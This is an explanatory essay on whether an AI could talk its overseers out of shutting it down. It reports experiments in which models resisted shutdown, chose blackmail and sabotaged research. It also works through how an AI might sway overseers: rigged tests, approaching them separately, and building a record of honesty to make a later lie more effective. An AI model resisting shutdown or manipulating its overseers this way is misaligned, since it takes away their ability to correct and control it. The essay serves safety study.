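An AI's messages can be informative when its interests and its overseer's are only partly opposed. Suppose an AI knows how much computing power a job needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and always wants 0.1 more than that. Its overseer wants to grant exactly what the job needs, and initially considers every amount equally likely. This is a version of Crawford and Sobel's main example, which *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) also studies. The overseer can't trust an exact figure, because the AI would inflate it, but she can learn whether the job is small or large.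 If the AI says "small" when the need is below 0.3 and "large" otherwise, she grants the average need for that range, 0.15 or 0.65. An AI whose job needs exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both grants, so the AI gains nothing by misreporting which side of 0.3 the need is on. The average grant is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.5, the same as the average need. The AI's bias therefore makes its reports vaguer without getting it more computing power on average. If it wanted at least 0.25 more than the job needs, she would learn nothing from its messages.

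The rejoinder therefore needs the overseer to be unsure of the AI's motives, or to need information that only the AI has, or to be less than fully rational. Doubt about its motives can be enough. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that a shutdown would black out a city, and she will hold off if that chance reaches 50%. An honest AI would warn her only if the danger were real, while a selfish one would warn her regardless. If she thinks the AI is honest with probability h, then after a warning she should believe in the blackout with probability

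0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − h)).

At h = 0.8 this is 68%, and she holds off. At h = 0.5 it is 46%, and she presses the button. Her decision changes at h = 4/7, or about 57%. If she would hold off only when the first figure reached 90%, she would need to be at least 95% sure that the AI is honest. A selfish AI can persuade her only because she thinks it may well be honest, so a record of telling the truth makes a later lie more effective.

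*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* similarly models cases between a fully committed sender and cheap talk. In its example, a central bank's official report is sometimes genuine and sometimes dictated by the country's leader, and the firm reading it can't tell which.

An overseer who needs the AI's information can't refuse to listen, but she could also ask someone else. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) describes earlier work showing that several competing senders can reveal the whole truth even when none of them shares the receiver's interests. This supports LeCun's idea of having one AI guard against another, as long as the two compete. Two copies of the same system might not compete, because both might try to stay on.

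An overseer may not be fully rational. She might learn from experience how often the AI's messages prove right, without reasoning about its motives. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) finds that under its model of such a receiver, cheap talk becomes equivalent to Bayesian persuasion. An AI that dealt with her for long enough might then no longer need a formal commitment to make its messages effective. Real overseers may also fall short of rationality in other ways, and only experiments can show how far.

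### One overseer or five

Suppose a system has five overseers and has a 20% chance of persuading each one. If any one of them can stop it, its chance of staying on is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If any one of them can grant it access to something dangerous, its chance of getting access is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The table adds two rules that fall between these.

| Rule | Overseers the AI must persuade | Chance if they decide independently | Chance if they all respond alike |
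|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can stop the system | 5 | 0.03% | 20% |
| Three must agree to stop it | 3 | 5.8% | 20% |
| Two must sign to grant access | 2 | 26% | 20% |
| Any one can grant access | 1 | 67% | 20% |

The last column assumes that an argument which persuades one overseer persuades them all. Independence is a less reasonable assumption here than for five machines that break down at random, because one system is talking to all five people. It can use the same argument on each, tell the second that the first has already agreed, and learn from every refusal. Even a little dependence greatly weakens the first rule. If all five respond alike in a quarter of cases and decide independently in the rest, the chance of persuading all of them is about 5%, more than 150 times what it would be if they always decided independently. Learning matters more under the last rule. If each refusal raises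 the system's chance with the next overseer by ten percentage points, the chance that at least one grants access rises from 67% to 93%.

Rational overseers aren't immune to this either. If all five start at 0.3, have a standard of 0.5 and see the result of the same rigged test, they will reach the same conclusion. The system then gets its way 60% of the time under every rule in the table, and the extra overseers make no difference. Suppose instead that the system arranges a separate test for each overseer, with results drawn independently, and the overseers don't share what they see. A safe system passes all five tests, while an unsafe one passes each with probability 3/7. The chance that at least one overseer sees a pass is 96%, so separate tests are better for a system that needs only one overseer to grant it access. A system that needs all five to leave it on does better with the single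 test, because its chance of passing five separate ones is only 31%.

Kamenica and Gentzkow warn that their method doesn't extend easily to cases like this, in which receivers care about one another's decisions and the sender can approach them privately. Each overseer should consider what her colleagues have seen. When any one signature is enough to grant access, hers matters only if the other four have refused. If they refused because the system failed their tests, it is certainly unsafe, since safe systems never fail, and she should refuse too, even though it passed her own test.

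## Tests of whether AI systems avoid being shut down

Researchers have tested whether language models avoid shutdown as Russell's coffee robot does. Early tests used questionnaires. When Ethan Perez and colleagues gave these to models in 2023, models with more training on human ratings expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). A questionnaire only records what a model writes about shutdown, so later researchers gave models tools and watched what they did.

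### Palisade's maths problems

Palisade Research, a non-profit group, ran the best-known of these experiments in 2025. It gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, which they had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned each model that its next request would shut it down. A compliant model would make the request anyway and stop there. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems.

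The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs in Palisade's tests. Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials in all, according to *Existential Indifference* (2026), so chance can't explain rates that high.

In those runs Palisade hadn't told the models to allow the shutdown. When it added that instruction to the user's message, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when Palisade told it to accept shutdown even if this interrupted its task, and 2% when Palisade told it that the instruction took priority over any other. *Existential Indifference* gives a higher peak, 97%, for models explicitly told not to interfere. The two accounts may describe different versions of the test, since Palisade varied both the wording of the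 instruction and where it appeared.

In February 2026 Palisade Research announced that it had demonstrated shutdown resistance on a physical robot. As in earlier tests, explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance rarer in simulated trials of the robot but did not end it.

### Unclear instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes the behaviour to conflicting instructions. The model must both finish its problems and accept a shutdown, and it may be unclear which comes first. The company's researchers built an environment similar to Palisade's and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply, even if the model only inspected its environment first.

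| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance notice that a shutdown message may appear and the model must comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it and it will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes only after the problems are finished | 100% |

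With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown either, in 500 runs each. This doesn't prove that they never would, because a model that resists shutdown 0.3% of the time would still show no resistance in 1,000 runs about one time in twenty. The researchers acknowledged that more runs might reveal some resistance.

Palisade had meanwhile published a follow-up, in which clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. When the Google DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their environment, it worked less well than their own. They concluded that the models' behaviour depends too much on wording for this test to reveal a drive to survive, although they did not rule out a mild preference for survival. They saw the results as a warning that an operator's unclear instructions could cause accidental harm.

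A commenter on the post argued that "ambiguity" was the wrong diagnosis. He thought the models recognise that staying on helps them finish the task, but give more weight to an explicit instruction to stop. He expected that reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, and doubted that anyone could write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that the results show a model trying to finish a particular task, which is different from a general tendency to preserve itself.

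The rejoinder doesn't depend on a general tendency to avoid shutdown, since an unfinished errand was enough to make Russell's robot resist. The last row of the table also fits LeCun's reply about what happens once the robot has delivered the coffee. Unlike Russell's robot, these models don't resist if the instruction to allow shutdown is clear enough. An operator can therefore prevent most of the problem if they foresee the conflict and the model continues to put such instructions first.

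Thorstad also objects that Palisade used only one kind of task, in which avoiding shutdown harmed nobody, so its results are far from showing that a future system would resist while causing a catastrophe. He argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, and that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is reasonable for the tests in which models were told to comply with shutdown, but without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

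### The blackmail scenario

Hinton has cited a different experiment. When Nicholas Thompson asked him in July 2025 what worried him most about current models, he mentioned one "deciding to blackmail the engineer who was going to turn it off" (transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2025). Hinton said nobody had trained the model to do that. He said it had absorbed a lot of text from the internet and figured out that blackmail was a good way to stay on, because it had goals it couldn't achieve if someone turned it off.

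Fortune (2025) describes a test in which Anthropic placed its Claude Opus 4 model in a fictional company. The model had access to emails showing that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible, also fictional, was having an affair. The testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions, and designed the scenario to leave it only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. It chose blackmail 84% of the time, according to Notebookcheck's *Anthropic’s Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail*.

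In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a larger study of sixteen models. Its main finding, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, was that models from every developer resorted to harmful behaviour, such as blackmail or leaking secrets, in at least some cases when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Opus 4's rate of harmful behaviour reached 96% on this test, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

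This supports the first premise of the rejoinder, that a system may act to prevent its own shutdown. It supports the premise about persuasive skill much less, because a threat works by making shutdown harm the overseer, who may still believe that shutting the system down is right. This threat also requires a secret, so it wouldn't work on an engineer with nothing to hide, however intelligent the system. Since no real engineer received the message, the experiment measured how often models made the threat, not how often people would give in to it.

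The scenario also left the model little room to argue its case. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's longer technical account of its work on the problem, reproduces the reasoning of a retrained model that considered persuading the manager, here called Kyle, by legitimate means. The model noted that a colleague had apparently already tried this and failed. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself, so a test that allowed such methods might have produced more pleading and less blackmail.

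Anthropic's researchers don't deny that the scenarios are artificial. A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), describes such results as early warning signs that developers should measure and address before giving AI agents more authority. That is a good reason to run contrived tests, but an operator can't use a 96% blackmail rate from a scenario with only one way out to predict how often blackmail would happen in an ordinary office.

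### Role-play from training text

Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI character might in science fiction. Almost all the post-training meant to make Claude 4 harmless had consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. They argue that, in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from predicting text. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

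They tested the explanation by changing what the models had read. Training an experimental model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Other experiments covered three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced its average rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

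Hinton was therefore largely right about where the behaviour came from. That doesn't mean Claude had a lasting wish to survive, and Gruber (2025) quotes Anthropic's report on the model as finding no significant signs of "coherent hidden goals". A real engineer would face the same threat whether or not Claude had such a wish, but developers can at least change the stories.

### Newer models

Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the company's test for it. Kutasov and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because the company trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The researchers say they can't rule out scenarios in which even Opus 4.5 would take harmful action.

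System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, contain mixed findings for 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. In its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Both assessments cover misbehaviour in general and provide little evidence about shutdown.

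In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues published *ShutdownMod*, the largest recent test of shutdown itself. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks and observed how a model responded. They used 50 tasks from each of two standard benchmarks and 50 recorded sessions with real developers. They tested seven models with six versions of the request at ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from an authorised operator.

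The models failed to stop in 3.6% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2, 0.8% on the other benchmark and 1.4% in the developer sessions. Biyani and colleagues also ran smaller tests without the signature check. In some of these, they hid a fake request to stop in the data a model was reading, and the right response was to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
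|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of genuine shutdown requests and all but one of the fake ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed both. An attacker can easily disable a model that stops for anyone, so some apparent shutdown avoidance may be caution about who is asking. On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common reason models gave for carrying on was suspicion of the request.

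Suspicion doesn't explain every failure. In the developer sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In some of these, the model got confused, agreeing to stop but choosing the option for postponing. In others, it put finishing the task ahead of stopping. Kimi K3, a 2026 model, was warned that it had nearly used up its computing budget and must stop, but wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

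Shutdown avoidance has become rarer on Anthropic's test, but no comparable series covers the whole industry. The lower rates in *ShutdownMod* than in Palisade's test (88% to 95%) don't show a decline, because Palisade's models could interfere with the shutdown mechanism, whereas *ShutdownMod* measured only how models responded to a request.

Low rates have also become harder to interpret, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Biyani and colleagues used two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The averages for the benchmarks were above 0.9. For the developer sessions, the average was 0.43 before the request to stop and 0.79 after it, so the request itself made the session look more like a test. Even so, 0.79 is close to the 0.81 that the same two models gave to transcripts of real use.

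Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In 89% of the runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply despite advance notice, Google DeepMind found that the model wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Lynch and colleagues found less sign of this effect in a simulation where Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes secretly undermined an experiment it objected to. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't.

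None of these experiments tests the behaviour that Hinton predicts. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent which manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would score as fully compliant. *Existential Indifference* describes a benchmark that comes closer. It asks a model to decide whether a newer system should replace an older one, casting it sometimes as the old system and sometimes as the new. A model shows bias if it invents drawbacks to switching when it is the old system and dismisses the same drawbacks when it is the new one. Such a model could mislead an overseer who relied on its advice, without making any threat, but the benchmark measures only the bias in the advice, not whether a person would follow it.

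## Experiments that set AI against human persuaders

The experiments available in 2025 broadly support Hinton's estimate that AI was by then about as persuasive as a person. In newer experiments, models have beaten champion debaters and people who persuade for a living in typed conversation. How much this matters to someone guarding a switch depends on why the models won and how long their effect lasted.

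### Short debates with GPT-4 and Llama

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, staged 600 short debates. They recruited 900 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, argued for a side the researchers assigned, and then rated their agreement again. One proposition was that students should have to wear school uniforms. The opponent was either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics.

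When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people who didn't have them. Odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.812/2.812, which gives the paper's headline figure that GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time when the two weren't equally persuasive. Because this figure leaves out ties, it doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed 64% of minds.

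Without the personal details, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% better than a person's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 16.2% worse to 77.3% better, so either side could have been ahead. Human debaters who received the details did no better than those who didn't. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that the details significantly improved GPT-4's performance (P = 0.04), but they withdrew this in *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. The correct P value is 0.07, so the experiment can't establish that tailoring the arguments helped.

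The researchers also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and its human opponents wrote more than it did. Later results suggest that writing so little may have made it considerably less persuasive.

Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) chose stronger opponents. In *This House Debates AI*, they entered Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people judged each debate without knowing who had taken part. The model won 51.2% of the 500 verdicts and came sixth out of 21 on average score. The margin of error on its win rate is at least four points either way, so this was a draw. The judges generally scored the model higher for clarity, confidence and formality, but rated the two sides equally convincing and equal on evidence. The judges were also in a different position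 from someone overseeing an AI, because the model was answering a rival's arguments and not the judges' own doubts.

### Why the pooled studies show rough parity

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) combined seven studies, including the GPT-4 debates, with 17,422 participants in total. Because the studies used different scales, the paper converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size. The pooled value was 0.02 in AI's favour. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the railway example, that would be half a point. The confidence interval, from −0.048 to 0.093, would run from a human lead of 1.2 points to an AI lead of 2.3.

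An average near zero can hide large differences that cancel out. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that about 76% of the variation among the results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Many of the comparisons were poor tests of what newer models can do. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by then. In seven of the twelve, people read a single message and couldn't reply. Two measured only how effective people thought a message was, which may not match how much it persuaded them. As the researchers added the studies in date order, the pooled estimate moved from a slight human lead towards zero.

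Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate these influences by analysing the type of model, the subject and the format together. Single messages came out much less persuasive than conversations, by 0.49 on the same scale. But GPT-3 also came out more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The analysis estimated six quantities from twelve results, and the researchers warn that it may be fitting chance patterns in the data. The rough parity between AI and humans is therefore an average over an old and very mixed set of experiments, and it is weak evidence of how persuasive a current model is in conversation.

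*AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure from an AI system that finds studies, extracts their numbers and pools them automatically. Given a similar question, the system pooled eight studies and got g = 0.143, or about 3.6 points on the same 100-point scale, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. The two teams share members, and the second describes the conclusions as broadly similar, although only the newer result shows a lead for AI. The newer figure deserves less trust because its question also allowed comparisons with messages that no human had written, and the system wrongly included a study of which messages people preferred. It also isn't much more up to date, since only one of the eight studies came out after the original search ended.

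### Matching AI against trained persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested much better-prepared humans against much newer models. They posted the results of four experiments in June 2026 and added a long-term follow-up in a revised version that November. In all, 6,923 persuadees held 18,978 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, supported the work.

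The first three experiments followed the same procedure. When a persuadee logged on, a computer randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader who was also online, or a control conversation with an AI about a neutral topic. The persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy. They took turns writing, typically for six turns and 14 minutes. Persuadees answered three questions about the policy on scales from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers averaged the three answers. Their estimates adjust for each persuadee's starting attitude, the issue and the number of earlier conversations, since many people took part more than once.

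The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, GPT, Grok and Gemini, instructed to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. Nobody could copy and paste, so the human persuaders had to write their own messages. The experts could choose their issues and research them beforehand, and they competed for cash bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Background | AI's lead, in percentage points |
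|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 members of the public from Prolific | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 laypeople who came through a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 world championship debaters, with about 1.5 hours of live practice | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, typically with some 10,000 conversations behind them | 5.9 |

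Skill helped the human persuaders, but none came close to matching AI. The debaters trailed AI by a little over half as much as laypeople did. The experienced canvassers did no better than the tournament winners. They moved persuadees by 6.9 points compared with the control group, while AI moved them by almost twice as much.

Because a class average can hide a few brilliant individuals, Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether any human persuader exceeded the AI average, and found none. People within each class differed surprisingly little, with a standard deviation of around 0.7 points. If ability is normally distributed with that spread, a debater who could close the 4.6-point gap would be more than six standard deviations above the average debater.

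In the first two experiments, slightly more people dropped out of conversations with humans than conversations with AI, which could have distorted the comparison. AI was still more persuasive when the researchers assumed the worst case, that the extra people who stayed with AI were the ones it had persuaded most.

These results are the strongest evidence so far for the rejoinder's premise about skill. At least in typed conversations about policy, a good human persuader achieves far less in 15 minutes than is possible with words alone. But the results don't show that persuasion has no limit, or that a much more capable model would be much more persuasive.

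### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In the second experiment, 43 elite debaters had a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at important moments in a conversation. AI still led them by 4.1 points.

It's not clear how much the coaching helped. The 4.6 points in the table come from an analysis that pools the experiments. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared uncoached debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, the gap was 6.0 points. Coaching may therefore have closed about a third of that gap, but the two experiments took place at different times, so other things could have changed too.

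The same experiment included a version of the AI limited to a human pace. At full speed, the AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while an elite debater took 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues made the slowed-down AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and set it a target of 51 words a message.

Models only loosely followed instructions about length, so the researchers reset the target every day. If E is the debaters' average length, p the share of conversations already collected and M the model's average so far, the next target was

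(E − pM) / (1 − p).

If a model had averaged 61 words over the first 40% of its conversations, its new target would be (51 − 0.4 × 61)/0.6, or about 44 words, to bring its final average back to 51. In practice, the slowed-down AI averaged 55 words.

The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than AI at full speed, and about as persuasive as the coached debaters. In the earlier GPT-4 debates, the model was restricted to a sentence or two at a time and was roughly as persuasive as its human opponents. That restriction now looks more important, since this is the result one would expect if AI's advantage comes from how much it can write.

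An operator could impose the same restriction. A system that may send only short, slow messages, rather than 300 words one second after a question, is easy to build. This would remove AI's lead over people, but it could still persuade them. AI at full speed moved persuadees by an average of 13.9 points in the first two experiments, so the slowed-down version must still have moved them by about nine. An overseer whom a very good human debater could persuade would still be at risk from the slowed-down AI.

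### Checkable claims, true and false

Hackenburg and colleagues think that AI wins by giving more information in a conversation. They used an automated system to pick out every checkable factual claim and search the web to verify it. AI at full speed made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers put the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 claims to 20 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The relationship was about as strong among the human groups alone. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, people trailed AI by only 0.9 points, with a confidence interval from 3.0 points behind to 1.1 ahead.

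Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or attentive listening, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-heavy ones. The AI used fewer emphatic words than people did, so sounding surer of itself doesn't explain its advantage. When the researchers slowed the AI down, persuadees' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them fell by roughly half as much.

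This evidence is strong but not conclusive. Averages for 13 groups fit a line far more neatly than thousands of individual conversations would. The researchers also never varied the number of claims by itself, since slowing the AI down also shortened its messages and gave the people it was trying to persuade more time to think of objections. Even if the number of claims matters, it isn't clear why. Each claim could persuade people a little more, or a longer list could be more likely to include an argument that suits a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

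Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Persuadees were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (the correlation was 0.05), and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

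Some of this persuasion was manipulation in the sense used earlier, at least where a model made claims despite having good evidence that they were false. People couldn't tell which parts were manipulation, so training overseers to spot lies may fail even when the AI is lying. They would have to check its claims, and 37 claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds. An engineer who knows the system well should do better than a member of the public hearing about an unfamiliar policy, but these experiments can't show how much better.

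### Real money for charity

Changing someone's answer on a survey is easier than getting them to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work which found that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be unrelated, and that conversations dense with information did less to prompt political action. Their fourth experiment therefore measured donations. After talking with an AI or a canvasser, the people being persuaded could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

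The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had performed well most consistently in the earlier experiments. Its instructions were to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised average donations by 6.6 points, or 6.6 pence of each £1. AI raised them by 21.3 points, 14.7 more than the canvassers did (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave anything was 6 points higher with AI than with the canvassers. Even if each of those extra donors had given the whole pound, they would account for only 6 of the 14.7 points, so most of the lead came from larger gifts.

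The people being persuaded also rated AI above the canvassers on all fourteen questions about how it had tried to persuade them, and found it more empathetic. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling that the AI or canvasser had been convincing. The result is hard to dismiss as politeness, because people gave up money. But it covers only one model and one popular cause, and the money was a bonus the researchers had just handed out.

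### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 persuadees from the first three experiments rated the same policies again, half of them at least ten months after the conversation. The table compares their attitudes with those of the control group.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
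|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About a seventh of AI's effect remained. The researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders, and AI's lead over them had shrunk to 1.5 points. They also could not detect a lasting effect on donations. When persuadees from the fourth experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to AI gave 1.4 points more than those who had talked to a canvasser, but the confidence interval ran from 2.2 points less to 5.0 more. A small lasting difference is possible, but not one close to the original 14.7 points.

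The researchers registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for the follow-up, which leaves more room for choices that happen to favour a result. However, people who had talked to AI came back for the follow-up at the same rate as people who had talked to humans.

Earlier experiments followed people for a month or two. David Rand, a professor at Cornell University whose team tested chatbots on voters, said that about half the effect remained after one month in Britain and a third in the United States, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), an AFP report. If an effect halved every month, about a thousandth of it would remain after ten. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a seventh remained, which suggests that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly, although the experiments differ too much for a firm comparison.

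The small effect that remained after ten months also helps to interpret the large initial one. People who were only telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear would have little reason to keep doing so for that long. Hackenburg and colleagues had also thought that AI's rapid messages might leave people less time to think of counterarguments. Opinions formed with less thought tend to fade faster, but AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did.

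Whether the fading should reassure an overseer depends on the decision. An AI trying to avoid a shutdown tonight needs the effect to last only until the danger has passed, so the relevant figure is 12.9 points, not 1.9. The same is true if it needs only one approval to get access to something dangerous, because it keeps the access after the approver's enthusiasm fades. A single conversation is less of a threat when people have to renew their refusal every day. But an AI that works alongside its overseers also talks to them every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

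### From paid volunteers to overseers

All these conversations took place in writing, which suited the AI but can't have suited canvassers, who usually persuade people by talking to them. Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which attentive listening over video added nothing, so speech may not make people much more persuasive. It might make AI less persuasive, because the AI would lose much of its advantage in word count. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, 294 words take two minutes to say, and an AI can't talk much faster than that and still be understood.

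The persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A trusted colleague might do better than a canvasser with the same arguments. But an overseer may have worked with an AI for years, and the formal models suggest that a record of honesty would make a later lie more effective. Nobody in these experiments argued the other side, whereas in a control room a second person or another AI could answer each claim as it was made.

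Several writers doubt that success in such experiments carries over to the real world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks it probably doesn't, and finds it surprisingly hard to know how persuasive AI is. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that it may be harder for AI to gain real influence than to persuade someone in conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, writes that AIs can win a debate with you but "can't make you listen."

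The researchers paid volunteers to sit through a conversation, and a political campaign can't count on that kind of attention. Hackenburg and colleagues accept the point and add that a message's reach may matter more than its persuasiveness. But this objection is much weaker for an overseer than for a voter. An AI trying to avoid being switched off needs the attention of only a few people, and reading what it writes may be part of their job. The more serious doubt is whether survey volunteers resemble people with a duty to be suspicious. AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that the researchers examined, but none consisted of trained overseers.

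An overseer would also know that they were talking to an AI, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants what they were talking to. This probably matters less than it seems. Rand's team told its participants beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, and Vanguard reports that opposition supporters in Canada and Poland still moved by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale. In the GPT-4 debates, about three in four participants who faced the model recognised it as an AI, and those who thought they were debating an AI agreed with their opponent more than those who thought they were debating a human. That could be because people find it easier to concede to a machine, or because they took a good argument as a sign that their opponent was an AI.

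However, the people in these experiments had no reason to think that the AI wanted anything for itself, since it had no stake in British policy or a charity's income. An overseer deciding whether to switch off an AI knows that it may have a stake in the decision, and in the cheap-talk models, that suspicion can be enough to make its messages worthless.

The people being persuaded had little at stake, since none of them could lose more than a £1 bonus. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI may be more or less persuasive when the consequences are serious.

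## Whether training on human text makes a system an expert persuader

Hinton attributes AI's skill at persuasion to the text it was trained on, from novels to Machiavelli. But a chatbot that persuades someone has also gone through post-training, and it usually has instructions about what to argue and how. The skill could come from any of these, and the remedy would depend on which. An operator can change an instruction in seconds, and a developer can redo post-training, but removing what a model learned from its original training text would largely mean training it again from the start.

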